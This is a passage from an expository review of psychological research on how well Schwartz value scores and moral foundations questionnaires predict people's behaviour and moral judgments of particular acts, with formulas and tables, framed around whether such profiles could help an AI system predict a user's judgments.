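Only tradition and self-direction in thought had correlations above 0.30 with several acts. The results for charitable giving are perhaps the most surprising. Tradition and societal security had the strongest correlations with donations, each at 0.13. Benevolence might not extend to strangers, but universalism should, and it predicted donations hardly any better than benevolence did.

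Values may motivate some behaviours even when the correlations are weak. Skimina and colleagues discuss acts that different people perform for opposite reasons, so that a value makes the act more common in one group and less common in another. Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that the link also depends on whether a person believes the act serves the value. Some experiments have even reversed the direction of a value's effect. Values could therefore influence behaviour a great deal even if a questionnaire profile, used with the same weights for everyone, predicted very little of it.

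### Reports by others and reports in real time

Researchers can avoid relying on a single person's answers by asking someone else about that person's behaviour. Fischer notes that values consistently correlate more weakly with observers' ratings of behaviour than with people's own, which he takes as a sign that self-reports may inflate the relationship. But a friend may not know how late someone studies before an exam or how often they lend things to neighbours. Friends also tend to share values, which can bias their ratings. The true correlation could therefore lie between those found with observer ratings and self-reports.

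In a second study, Skimina and colleagues tried to reduce memory errors by asking 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes. Participants answered in their own words and rated how important nine values had been to them during the activity. The researchers analysed 9,416 acts, about 25 per person, and found meaningful associations between the values and the activities.

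These associations involve what Skimina and colleagues call value states, the goals that matter to someone at a particular moment. The questionnaire measures value traits, the general priorities a person brings to every situation. Someone who values benevolence highly is more sensitive to occasions for kindness but does not act on it all day. If a person rates benevolence as important while looking after a sick child, the rating mostly reflects the situation. To predict the act, a researcher would need to know both the person's general priorities and which of them the situation would bring out.

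Fischer also cites research in which values were more relevant to people's intentions for distant situations than for near ones, perhaps because practical obstacles matter less when an event is far off. So Maria's values could predict her opinion about a clerk she has never met better than they predict what she would do if a colleague confessed to her tomorrow.

### Choices in economic games

According to Fischer, economic games are the only setting in which researchers have systematically studied values and actual behaviour. Participants divide money or points between themselves and others, so giving more leaves them with less. Most of the studies are small. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* (Nezlek, 2024) reviews several of them, including Schwartz's study of cooperation, which had 90 students, and two charity games with 46 and 81 participants. With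 46 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant, so significant results from a study that size are likely to overstate the true relationship.

The small studies' results also differ for some values. Conformity was associated with cooperation in Schwartz's study but was unrelated to giving in the charity game with 46 players. Hedonism was associated with keeping more for oneself in both studies, but had no significant relationship with how much 257 students gave away in another game. Fischer concludes that universalism is the only value with a reliable effect across many game studies.

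Nezlek's own study is much larger. He had 1,655 American students make nine choices about how to divide points with an imaginary stranger. In the example that explained the task, they could take 500 points and give the stranger 500, take 550 and give 300, or take 500 and give 100. Anyone who made at least six choices of the same kind counted as prosocial, individualistic or competitive. No money changed hands, so students had less to lose by being generous than they would in a game played for real money.

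Prosocial students scored higher on universalism, benevolence and conformity and lower on power, achievement and hedonism. Membership in the three groups accounted for 4.0% of the variance in power, 3.7% in universalism, 1.9% in benevolence and about 1% each in conformity, achievement and hedonism. The groups did not differ reliably on tradition, security, self-direction or stimulation. Because the game involved a stranger, Nezlek also wrote two new items about benevolence towards people in general, but group membership accounted for only 1.7% of the variance in these, no improvement on the 1.9% for benevolence.

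About 70% of the students were prosocial, so predicting that every student would be prosocial would be right that often. If power scores are normally distributed with the same spread among prosocial and other students, using them too would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because hardly any students have power scores high enough to make selfish choices the better guess. Combining several values would help only a little more, because the values overlap.

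Nezlek left out the roughly 12% of students whose choices were too mixed to classify, and removing people in the middle tends to exaggerate differences. But he measured power with only two items, whose alpha was 0.41. Correcting for this low reliability would raise the 4.0% to about 10%.

Small correlations are less of a problem for researchers who want to understand why people behave as they do, as long as the correlations are reliable. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, a meta-analysis of prosocial and antisocial behaviour, compares the pattern of correlations across all the values to find which motives the two kinds of behaviour share and which set them apart.

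### When a value matters a great deal

An ordinary correlation summarises a whole sample in one number. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, suspected that the relationship between a value and behaviour differs between people who care about the value and people who don't. In a large and varied sample, they estimated quantile correlations, which measure the relationship at different points along the distribution of a value's importance.

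The relationship between a value and behaviour was stronger among people who rated the value as more important. For example, people who rate stimulation 1 or 2 out of 6 might go skydiving equally rarely, while those who rate it 6 might go quite a lot more often than those who rate it 5. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern for behaviours with strong practical constraints, such as the share of spending that goes on clothing and footwear. This makes it less likely that the pattern resulted from choosing behaviours that obviously express a value.

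The finding gives researchers a reason to focus mostly on the values a person ranks highest. A linear model will underestimate the influence of those values and overestimate that of the rest, so a curved model could predict somewhat better. The low overall correlations still describe the whole population, since weaker links among people who care little about a value offset the stronger links among people who care a lot. Part of the pattern could also be a floor effect, because people who give a value little importance rarely perform the matching acts, which leaves little variation to predict.

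Lee and colleagues measured both values and behaviour by self-report, which may have inflated the link between them. Their result also concerns only one value at a time. Maria puts great weight on the welfare of people close to her, which should make her benevolence score more informative than average. But if she rated following rules just as highly, both scores would be informative and would lead to opposite predictions.

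### Social norms

Benevolence was among the weakest predictors of behaviour in Bardi and Schwartz's studies, even though people in most countries rank it as their most important value. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms partly obscure the effect of values. People who care little for benevolence still help their friends because others expect it, so helpfulness varies less with the value. This result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that links are stronger when people consider a value important, because Lee and colleagues compared people who give the same value different importance, whereas Bardi and Schwartz compared one value with another.

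A strong norm limits the correlation between values and behaviour, even if values fully determine who breaks the norm. Suppose 95% of people keep a promise to a friend and the 5% who break it are exactly those with the lowest benevolence scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the correlation between benevolence and keeping the promise would be only 0.47, or an R² of 22%. If half the people kept the promise, the correlation could be at most 0.80.

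The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* supports it by citing earlier work in which values were much more strongly linked to empathy among men than among women, who are expected to be empathetic. Hanel and colleagues' account of the differences between countries also fits. But *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* (2019) tested the explanation directly and found no support for it. If norms weaken the links between values and behaviour, those links should be weakest for the values people consider most important and for the most frequent behaviours, but neither pattern was statistically significant. The test compared only 19 values, so it could reliably detect only a fairly strong tendency.

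The same study found a correlation of 0.79 between achievement and the behaviours that express it, but only 0.07 for self-direction in action. In Bardi and Schwartz's 2003 study, achievement was only marginally related to behaviour. Which values best predict behaviour therefore seems to depend on the population and the acts chosen.

Prediction doesn't depend much on whether norms are the right explanation. If nearly everyone keeps promises to friends, a researcher can predict that Maria will too without knowing her values. Knowing someone's values helps most when norms are weak or conflict, as when the clerk must choose between loyalty to a friend and the hospital's rules.

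### Single acts and aggregated behaviour

Defenders of value measures reply that the measures should be tested against many acts rather than one. Any single act depends on mood, opportunity and other circumstances that have little to do with values. Over many acts these influences tend to cancel out, so the overall pattern should reflect the person's general priorities. Psychologists have made the same argument about personality traits and attitudes, which also predict aggregated behaviour better than single acts.

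The size of the gain depends on how closely the acts are related. If each of $k$ acts correlates at $r$ with a value and the acts correlate at $\rho$ with one another, their average correlates with the value at

$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

If a value correlates at 0.15 with each act ($r$) and the acts correlate at 0.15 with each other ($\rho$), the value explains 2% of the variance in a single act, 10% in the average of ten acts and 14% in the average of a hundred. Adding more acts could never raise this above 15%, because the average comes to reflect whatever the acts have in common, and the value is only one part of that.

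Skimina and colleagues found a gain of about this size. When they combined the ten acts most closely related to each value, the correlation with the value averaged 0.32, or an R² of about 10%. The correlations ranged from 0.25 for face and for tolerance to 0.45 for tradition and for self-direction in thought. These figures overstate how well values would predict behaviour in new data, because the researchers picked the ten acts using the same data they used to measure the correlations.

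Selecting acts this way can produce a sizeable correlation by chance alone. If none of the 209 acts were related to any value or to one another, the ten largest chance correlations with a given value in a sample of 703 would average about 0.09, and those ten acts combined would correlate with the value at about 0.28. The chance figure is lower for the real acts because they overlap. For example, people who drink in bars also get hangovers. The strongest single correlations are also far too large to be due to chance. Choosing the acts in one half of the sample and measuring the correlation in the other would give a fairer estimate.

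The reply succeeds as a defence of Schwartz's theory, which describes values as general goals and was never meant to predict every act. It is also good enough for a researcher who wants to know how religiously or adventurously someone has behaved over a year. But it does not help an AI system that has to get a single judgment right.

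## How well moral foundations predict judgments of particular acts

Moral foundations theory covers only right and wrong, so its questionnaire should be better than Schwartz's at predicting what people think of the hospital clerk. The scores predict how harshly people judge a set of similar acts, but they predict judgments of any one act much less well. The political differences for which the theory is best known mostly disappear when people compare concrete acts.

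### Foundation scores and politics

*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports four studies in which liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. *Are moral foundations heritable? Probably* (Haidt, 2016) reports how strongly each foundation correlated with conservatism among 28,596 people, mostly Americans, who had taken an early version of the questionnaire. The correlations were −0.29 for care, −0.43 for fairness, 0.43 for loyalty, 0.55 for authority and 0.54 for sanctity. Single foundations therefore shared between 9% and 30% of their variance with ideology.

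Those figures are probably too high for the general public, because the researchers gathered much of their data from volunteers on their own website, YourMorals.org. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) compared 192,870 of those volunteers with 33,804 people from 89 independent samples. The basic differences between liberals and conservatives appeared in both groups, but the effects in the website data seemed inflated, partly because the volunteers were interested in politics. The links between moral foundations and political orientation also varied between countries, and between Black and white respondents. Most of the samples were American, as Castilla-Estévez points out in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, so the pooled results are a weaker guide to other countries.

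In one survey of 416 Americans aged 18 to 40, recruited to include equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, the correlations with ideology were only 0.16 to 0.25 in absolute size, which corresponds to 3% to 6% of the variance.

The scores may do better on particular issues. Haidt and his colleagues found that sanctity scores strongly predict attitudes on many political issues, even after accounting for people's self-reported position from left to right. This matters when deciding whether to use the questionnaire, because it has thirty questions and people can report their politics in one. But some of the items, such as one that calls chastity an important virtue, closely resemble the issues they are used to predict.

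### Ratings of concrete violations

The same 416 people also judged concrete acts. They rated the Moral Foundations Vignettes, 132 one-sentence scenes that mostly describe a violation of a single foundation, on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". In one fairness vignette, a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon. In one for loyalty, a coach celebrates with the opposing team's players after they win. (The set also covers liberty, which the questionnaire doesn't measure, and some harmless oddities, such as eating ice cream with a fork.)

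The table compares people's questionnaire scores with their overall ratings of each kind of vignette. The harm vignettes have two rows because ratings of emotional and physical harm formed separate clusters.

| Kind of vignette | Correlation with the matching foundation score | Variance explained by that score | Variance explained by all five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care: emotional harm | 0.50 | 25% | 30% |
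| Care: physical harm | 0.51 | 26% | 30% |
| Fairness | 0.40 | 16% | 17% |
| Loyalty | 0.56 | 31% | 34% |
| Authority | 0.51 | 26% | 33% |
| Sanctity | 0.58 | 34% | 38% |

These correlations are much higher than most of those between Schwartz values and behaviour. Some of the difference is probably due to rating habits, since the same people gave both sets of answers in one survey. Care scores correlated at 0.36 even with ratings of the sanctity vignettes, including one in which a morgue worker eats pizza off a dead body, which causes nobody pain. A general tendency to judge strictly could produce this correlation without any special concern for care.

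The scores also separate the kinds of violation rather poorly. Fairness scores correlated more strongly with ratings of emotional harm (0.45) and physical harm (0.44) than with ratings of unfair acts (0.40). Judgments of the authority vignettes correlated at 0.51 with authority, 0.50 with loyalty and 0.47 with sanctity, so the three binding scores predicted them about equally well. When all five scores were used together to predict each kind of judgment, the matching score was always the strongest predictor, though often by a margin too small to be sure of.

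A rating of one vignette is harder to predict than a summary of sixteen or seventeen. Nobody reported how closely ratings of similar vignettes correlate, but suppose the correlation is about 0.4. For a single vignette, the formula for aggregated acts would then reduce the variance explained from 17% to about 7% for fairness, and from 38% to about 17% for sanctity. The scores would still help predict single ratings, but only modestly.

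Even this test favours moral foundations, because the researchers who wrote the vignettes removed the ambiguous ones. They kept a vignette only if at least 60% of respondents chose the intended foundation as the main reason the act was wrong, and fewer than 20% chose any other single foundation. The clerk's case would have failed because it involves loyalty to the friend, the authority of the hospital's rules, and care for the sick parent who needs the medicine.

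To predict which side Maria takes, a researcher would want to know whether she cares more about loyalty or about authority. Unfortunately, people who score high on one usually score high on the other. When two scores correlate at $r$ and have equal variances, the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\text{rel}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{rel}_x + \text{rel}_y) - r}{1 - r}$$

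In Haidt's data, alpha was 0.70 for loyalty and 0.75 for authority. If the two scores correlate at about 0.65, as they did among the Norwegian respondents, the difference between them has a reliability of only about 0.2. So about four fifths of the variation in that difference would be noise, and it is the very quantity that the case turns on. (The 416 Americans had a correlation of 0.70 between loyalty and authority, which would make matters worse.)

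### Which of two acts is worse

Two political scientists suspected that the questionnaire exaggerates moral differences between left and right. If people cannot observe their own quick intuitions, as the theory holds, they may instead give answers that make sense of their politics. They may also picture different situations. When asked how much "respect for authority" matters, one person might think of a child being rude to a parent and another of a soldier refusing an order.

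In February 2022 the political scientists had the polling company YouGov show people pairs of concrete acts and ask which was more wrong. They used 74 of the vignettes, lightly edited to suit both countries, with 1,598 respondents in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States. One pair compared a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work with a man who left his dog out in the rain as a punishment. Respondents could also say the two were about the same. Each person judged six pairs, which came to 9,472 comparisons in the UK and 14,063 in the US.

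The analysis gave each act $j$ a severity, $\alpha_j$. Leaving aside the "about the same" answers, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(j \text{ worse than } j')}{P(j' \text{ worse than } j)} = \alpha_j - \alpha_{j'}, \qquad \alpha_j = \mu_{f(j)} + \nu_j$$

If one act is 1 point more severe than another, about 73% of people comparing the two will pick it as worse. The term $\mu_{f(j)}$ is the average severity of acts that violate the same foundation, and $\nu_j$ is the part of the severity particular to the act. The foundation violated explained 38% of the differences in severity between acts in the UK and 31% in the US, so about two thirds of the differences depended on something else. Violations of every foundation ranged from fairly mild to serious.

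Respondents also placed themselves on a seven-point scale from left to right (or liberal to conservative), so the researchers could estimate how severely each group judged the violations. People further to the right put somewhat more weight on loyalty and authority and less on care, as the theory predicts. But ideology made almost no difference to how people judged violations of fairness or sanctity. The fairness vignettes are mostly about cheating rather than inequality, which later versions of the theory treat as a separate concern. Every ideological group judged violations of care, fairness or sanctity more severely, on average, than disloyal or disrespectful acts.

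To check whether comparing items in pairs makes any two groups look similar, the researchers ran a second experiment in April 2023, in which 2,321 Americans compared pairs of items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Half chose which of two considerations was more relevant to their moral thinking, and the other half chose which of two statements they agreed with more. This time the familiar divide appeared, with liberals favouring care and fairness and conservatives giving similar weight to all five foundations.

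The table shows how closely the rankings of different groups correlated, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Groups compared | Concrete acts, UK | Concrete acts, US | Questionnaire items, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.97) | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.95) | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.68) |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 (0.26 to 0.89) | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.91) | 0.05 (−0.43 to 0.54) |

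How people voted also made little difference to how they ranked the severity of the acts. The rankings of Trump voters and Biden voters correlated at 0.95, and those of people who voted to leave the European Union and people who voted to remain correlated at 0.98.

The gap between acts and abstract items is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The intervals in the last column are so wide because there were only 30 questionnaire items. The acts also differed far more in severity than the items did in importance. When some acts are plainly much worse than others, two groups can disagree by the same amount about each act and still rank the acts very similarly.

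### What agreement between groups can hide

The 31% and 38% are shares of the variation between cases ($c_j$ in the earlier model). They don't measure how Maria differs from other people, so these results don't show that foundation scores explain a third of moral judgment or that people hardly disagree about concrete acts.

The political scientists also grouped people by ideology and did not measure the foundation scores of those who judged the acts. Ideology is a poor substitute for those scores. Among the 416 Americans, ideology correlated at 0.21 with sanctity scores, which correlated at 0.58 with judgments of sanctity violations. If ideology affected those judgments only through the scores, its correlation with them would be about 0.12 (0.21 × 0.58). Left and right could therefore agree closely on average while the scores still predicted a good deal about individuals' judgments. The actual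 correlation in that sample was 0.23, but the larger experiment found no relationship between ideology and judgments of sanctity violations. The larger experiment used nationally representative samples and comparisons instead of ratings, which may explain the difference.

Group averages can also agree when individuals do not. If people's idiosyncratic opinions about each act had twice the variance of the acts' average severity, the rankings of two random people would correlate at only 0.33. The average rankings of two groups of 500 would still correlate at over 0.99, because the idiosyncratic opinions cancel out. Each person in the experiment made only six comparisons, too few to measure how much individuals disagreed in this way. The experiment did show that public consensus about the acts accounts for far more of individuals' judgments than their political group does, so most of the remaining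 disagreement has little to do with left and right.

Some of that disagreement is visible in the ratings collected when the vignettes were chosen. About 30 people rated each vignette. Among those who read about a woman lying about how many vacation days she had taken, 60% said she had violated fairness and 23% said she had done nothing morally wrong.

### Acts with politics left out

One objection to the pairs experiment is that its vignettes deliberately exclude overtly political content and references to particular social groups. They describe acts such as cheating in a marathon, which are rarely election issues. A set of acts that included abortion or flag burning might have divided left from right much more sharply.

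The two political scientists consider the omission an advantage. If they had asked about abortion, people might have taken their answers from their party's position, and a wide gap would not have shown that their moral intuitions differed. This is a good reason for the omission if the aim is to test whether moral intuitions cause political disagreement, but a weaker one if the aim is to predict opinions. A developer who wants to know what a user thinks about abortion doesn't need to know whether the opinion came from intuition or a party, and the experiment offers no evidence on how well foundation scores would predict it.

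Small political details can change how people judge an act. In one experiment in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, researchers rewrote some vignettes to specify a liberal or conservative target group and left others unchanged. The effect of people's own ideology on their moral answers depended on which group was the target. A conservative might object more than a liberal to disrespect for authority in general, but less when the authority is liberal. No fixed weight on the authority score could predict both reactions, and people's beliefs about who is vulnerable to harm make their judgments even harder to predict.

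### How stable the scores are

In 2017, political scientist Kevin Smith and colleagues reported that the moral foundations scores of Australian twins changed substantially between about 2008 and 2010. Scores that change this much are a problem for a developer who collects a questionnaire profile once and uses it for years. The changes in scores did little to explain changes in political attitudes, and the researchers found little evidence that the scores were heritable.

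Haidt objected that the first survey had barely measured the foundations. It used two items for each, whereas he and his colleagues recommend six and accept no fewer than four. In his data, the average alpha was 0.74 with six items, 0.71 with four and 0.53 with the two that Smith and colleagues had used. The average correlation with ideology fell from 0.45 with six items to 0.29 with two. He argued that the study had measured the foundations much less accurately than what it compared them with, and had mistaken the resulting error for change in the foundations.

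The objection has merit, because if a perfectly stable trait is measured once with a reliability of 0.53 and once with 0.71, the two sets of scores will correlate at only about 0.61. Smith and colleagues had defended their short scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with longer ones, but Haidt pointed out that the longer scales contained the same two items. He used random digits to show that this overlap alone can produce a high correlation. The average of two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of those two columns and two more.

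*Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019) returned to the question with three sets of repeated surveys and found no evidence that poor measurement explained the earlier result. According to Penn State, where Hatemi works, the data came from over a thousand Americans in a national election survey, more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans recruited online. Political attitudes were again more stable than foundation scores. Ideology also predicted foundation scores two or three times better than the scores predicted ideology. Hatemi and colleagues describe this last result as "some evidence" that political beliefs shape moral evaluations, at least as the questionnaire measures them.

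Haidt had already offered a different explanation for why ideology is stable. In his view, people's politics are tied to their public identity and friendships, so someone who becomes more compassionate after travelling in a poor country may well keep voting for the same party. A small change in someone's foundations would therefore probably not change their ideology. The two sides disagree about what this stability proves, and better questionnaires alone would not settle the question.

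For prediction, whether moral foundations shape ideology or the reverse matters less than how much the scores add to the answer to a simple question about politics. If people adjust their answers to fit their ideology, part of each score repeats what that question would show. Some of the rest is noise. Rehren found that 10% to 20% of people reversed their answers to agreement items when asked again a year or more later. A developer could reduce the noise by giving the full questionnaire more than once and averaging the results, but this would lose the brevity that made a short profile attractive.

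### Offensive remarks and people's own conduct

AI developers often pay people to label text as offensive, and these annotators often disagree. If moral foundations explained the disagreements, developers could use annotators' moral foundations scores to predict who would object to which text. The vignettes about emotional harm offer indirect evidence, because most of them describe mockery or insults, such as a woman commenting out loud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans.

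Together, the five scores explained 30% of the differences between people in how wrong they found these scenes overall. Care was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.50. Political ideology barely predicted the ratings (−0.05), so the scores contained information that a question about politics would have missed. For a single remark, the scores would explain about 13% of the differences, again assuming that ratings of similar scenes correlate at 0.4.

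Real annotation is probably harder to predict than responses to the vignettes, which specify who is being cruel to whom. An annotator often sees a sentence without knowing the speaker, the target or the tone of voice. Two people with the same care score could label a joke differently because only one of them recognised it as a joke. Even if the score perfectly predicted how strongly people object to cruelty, a developer could not use it to predict what they would consider cruel.

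Foundation scores predict what people say they would do themselves even less well. The 416 Americans also completed the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which measures how willing people are to violate a moral norm for money, for example by kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. The five questionnaire scores explained 5% to 12% of the differences in these answers, depending on the foundation, compared with 17% to 38% for judgments of other people's violations. The sacredness questions have a different format from the questionnaire, so people's rating habits inflate the relationship less, which may account for some of the drop.

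These answers come closer to measuring behaviour, but they are still hypothetical because no money changed hands. Psychologists who compared the everyday moral behaviour of people with different politics found mostly subtle differences. Maria's loyalty score would probably predict what she thinks of a nurse who betrays a friend better than it would predict whether she would report a friend of her own.

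## Why people with the same values judge the same case differently

Suppose Maria's colleague Tom has the same value scores as she does, and both put great weight on the welfare of people close to them. Maria thinks that if the clerk reported the theft, the clerk's friend would lose a job and the parent would lose a supply of medicine, so she wants the clerk to keep quiet. Tom believes expired medicine is dangerous, so he wants the clerk to report the theft before the parent gets hurt. They disagree about the case because they hold different beliefs about the medicine, which values questionnaires don't measure.

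### Weights and beliefs

Ponizovskiy and colleagues use the term "value-instantiating belief" for a belief like Tom's that a particular act or policy serves or harms a particular value. They argue that a value can influence an attitude only through such a belief. People who value safety prefer cars they believe to be safe, but if they thought all cars were equally safe, valuing safety would not help them choose.

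A simple way to formalise this is to write person $i$'s judgment of case $j$ as a sum over values:

$$J_{ij} = \sum_k w_{ik}\,b_{ijk}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight the person gives to value $k$, and $b_{ijk}$ is how far the person believes the act serves that value, from −1 (harms it greatly) to 1 (serves it greatly). A questionnaire profile contains only the weights. Researchers who predict judgments from it have to supply the beliefs themselves, and they usually assume the same ones for everybody. At best, they use the average belief, $\bar{b}_{jk}$, which splits the judgment in two:

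$$J_{ij} = \sum_k w_{ik}\,\bar{b}_{jk} + \sum_k w_{ik}\,d_{ijk}$$

where $d_{ijk}$ is how far the person's belief departs from the average. Value scores can predict the first sum. The second belongs to the part of the person-by-case interaction that they miss.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues give the example of electric cars. Someone who cares about nature will like or dislike the cars depending on whether they think the cars help or harm it. Suppose half of a population gives nature a weight of 5, the other half gives it a weight of 1, and nothing else affects their opinion of the cars. In each group, half believe the cars help nature (+1) and half believe they harm it (−1). Multiplying weight by belief gives opinions of +5 or −5 in the first group and +1 or −1 in the second. The average is zero in both groups, so the value does not correlate with opinion, even though it determines how strongly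 everyone feels.

If the two beliefs are not equally common, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{m\,\sigma_w}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + (1 - m^2)\,\mu_w^2}}$$

where $m$ is the average belief, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of the weights (3 and 2 in this example).

| People who believe electric cars help nature | Correlation between the value and opinions | Variance explained |
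|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.11 | 1% |
| 75% | 0.31 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

When three quarters of people agree, the value explains only 9% of the differences in opinion, even though the example includes no measurement error or competing values. The example assumes that how much people care about nature is unrelated to whether they think the cars help. If those who care more are also more likely to think the cars help, the correlation will be higher.

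Weak correlations between a value and people's judgments cannot alone show that differing beliefs are responsible, because a value that influenced nobody would also have a correlation of zero. A better test is to change people's beliefs and see whether the correlation changes.

### An experiment that changed the beliefs

Ponizovskiy and colleagues ran such a test online with 1,724 people, most of them in the United States. Participants filled in the 57-item values questionnaire and then read three vignettes, each in a randomly assigned version. One version presented an act as serving a value, another presented it as harming the value, and a third gave no information about the value.

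In one vignette, a well-qualified immigrant applied for an IT job. The version meant to serve universalism added that he had faced discrimination in his job search, and the version meant to harm it added that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment. In another, participants considered sharing a ride with a stranger whose reviews either called him "extremely careful" or suggested that he had been partying before the trip. In the last, the instructor of a training course either demanded complete trust and had students memorise the material, or asked challenging questions and didn't avoid controversy.

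The table shows how many points a participant's attitude to the act rose or fell, on a seven-point scale, with each extra point of importance they gave the value. The last column shows how much of the variance in attitudes the interaction between value and version explained, as a share of what the other predictors left unexplained.

| Act | Value | Version serving the value | Neutral version | Version harming the value | Interaction |
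|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring the applicant | Universalism (concern) | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.32 | 5.4% |
| Sharing the ride | Security (personal) | 0.22 | −0.31 | −0.28 | 1.9% |
| Taking the course | Conformity (rules) | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 1.0% |

In all three vignettes, people who cared more about the value favored the act more when it served that value and less when it harmed it. For example, people who cared most about universalism were the most willing to hire the applicant in one version and the least willing in another. Interactions in psychology typically explain about 1% of the variance, so the hiring result is large by comparison and the course result is ordinary.

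Ponizovskiy and colleagues also predicted that both altered versions would differ from the neutral one. Across three vignettes and two outcomes (attitude and intention), this gave 12 predictions, 8 of which were confirmed. The failures suggest that participants brought their own beliefs to the vignettes. People who valued security disliked the idea of a ride with a stranger even when they knew nothing about his driving, and bad reviews did not strengthen the link between valuing security and disliking the ride. Participants also considered hiring the immigrant just as fair in the neutral version as in the one that mentioned discrimination.

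The harassment accusation is a more serious problem because hiring someone who may have harassed an employee is arguably a different act, not the same act interpreted differently. Ponizovskiy and colleagues reply that they avoided contradictions between versions, and that people in real life also get their information from different sources. This is reasonable, but in all three vignettes the facts differed between versions. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs can reverse a value's effect, but not how often people who know the same facts hold opposite beliefs.

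The interaction might also understate how much beliefs matter. The analysis compared the versions people read, and two people who read the same version could still have disagreed about whether the ride was safe.

### The same value in different countries

If people learn from those around them which acts express a value, the same value should be linked to different acts in different countries. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to list situations in which particular values mattered. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians and 3% of the Indians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin. For creativity, 57% of the British and 6% of the Indians mentioned art.

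These were the only two large differences between countries, and the variation within each country was much greater. Across the 23 values, at least half of the respondents gave the same example only seven times in Brazil, seven times in the UK and never in India, where the answers, written in English, were often hard to interpret. People from the same place therefore often think of different acts when they rate the same value.

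People may see an act as an example of a value even if it doesn't come to mind when they think of that value. In earlier research by Maio, participants considered discrimination against left-handed people as unfair as discrimination against women. But thinking about discrimination against women, the more typical example, had a stronger effect on how they treated others afterwards. Two people could therefore share a value and agree on what violates it, but still act differently because only one of them thought of the value at the time.

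The same value is sometimes linked to opposite opinions in different countries. Hanel and colleagues cite surveys in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. In most European countries, people who cared more about equality in the abstract also supported gender equality more, but in Turkey they supported it slightly less.

The same values can also go with different political positions in different countries. Barni, Vieno and Roccato (2016), in *Living in a non-communist vs. in a post-communist European country*, analysed data from 41,080 people in 20 countries. In countries without a communist past, people with conservative values tended to place themselves on the right, while in post-communist countries they tended to favour economic redistribution, usually a left-wing policy. *Political Conservatism and Left–Right Orientation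 in 28 Eastern and Western European Countries* reports that resistance to change and acceptance of inequality went with a right-wing orientation in the West, but that the links were sometimes positive and sometimes negative in former communist countries.

One explanation is that people who value stability want to keep or restore a familiar order, which in some countries was socialist. But "left" and "right" also refer to different parties and policies in different countries, so the labels could account for part of the reversal. Ponizovskiy and colleagues point out that researchers have tended to infer people's beliefs from general knowledge or use them to explain results afterwards. The reversals fit their theory but are not a direct test of it.

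### Who is vulnerable to harm

Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, did measure beliefs. They argue that people of all political views base moral judgments on harm, but disagree because they make different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to it. In the formula above, this would mean that liberals and conservatives give similar weight to preventing harm but differ in how much harm they think an act does.

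In one study, 400 Americans rated how vulnerable six targets were to harm, mistreatment and victimization. The targets included undocumented immigrants, state troopers and the American flag. Participants also judged a scenario about each target, such as students burning the flag. Political orientation alone explained 31% of the differences in judgments of scenarios liberals usually condemn and 21% for those conservatives usually condemn. The vulnerability ratings explained another 11% and 10%, respectively.

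In a study of 932 Americans, Womick and colleagues found that vulnerability ratings explained differences in moral judgments beyond those explained by political orientation and moral foundations scores together. The ratings explained a further 10% of the differences in judgments of harm to the environment, 5% for marginalised groups, 4% for religious targets such as the Bible, and 2% for powerful people such as police officers. The test slightly favoured the vulnerability ratings because the researchers used a 20-item version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and merged its five scores into two, but the ratings still contained information that the general scores missed. The ratings were also stable, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.93 between answers a week apart.

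Womick and colleagues criticise moral foundations theory as circular because its questionnaire asks for moral judgments much like those the theory is supposed to explain. Their own measure has a milder form of the same problem. It uses the words "mistreatment" and "victimization", which already imply wrongdoing, so people may call the flag vulnerable because they object to burning it.

An experiment helps to rule this out as the whole explanation. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* that 506 people read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Those who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less immoral, and those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more immoral. The writing may have changed these judgments by arousing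 sympathy, without changing anyone's beliefs.

People on the left and right disagreed mostly about how much more vulnerable some groups are than others. Even at the political extremes, both sides considered immigrants and transgender people more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives, but the gap was much larger on the left. Differences of degree weaken the link between a value and a judgment less than opposite beliefs do. All the participants were American, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

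### Trade-offs within one case

Many difficult cases involve acts that serve one value and harm another. Knowing which value a person ranks higher isn't enough to predict how they will judge such a case.

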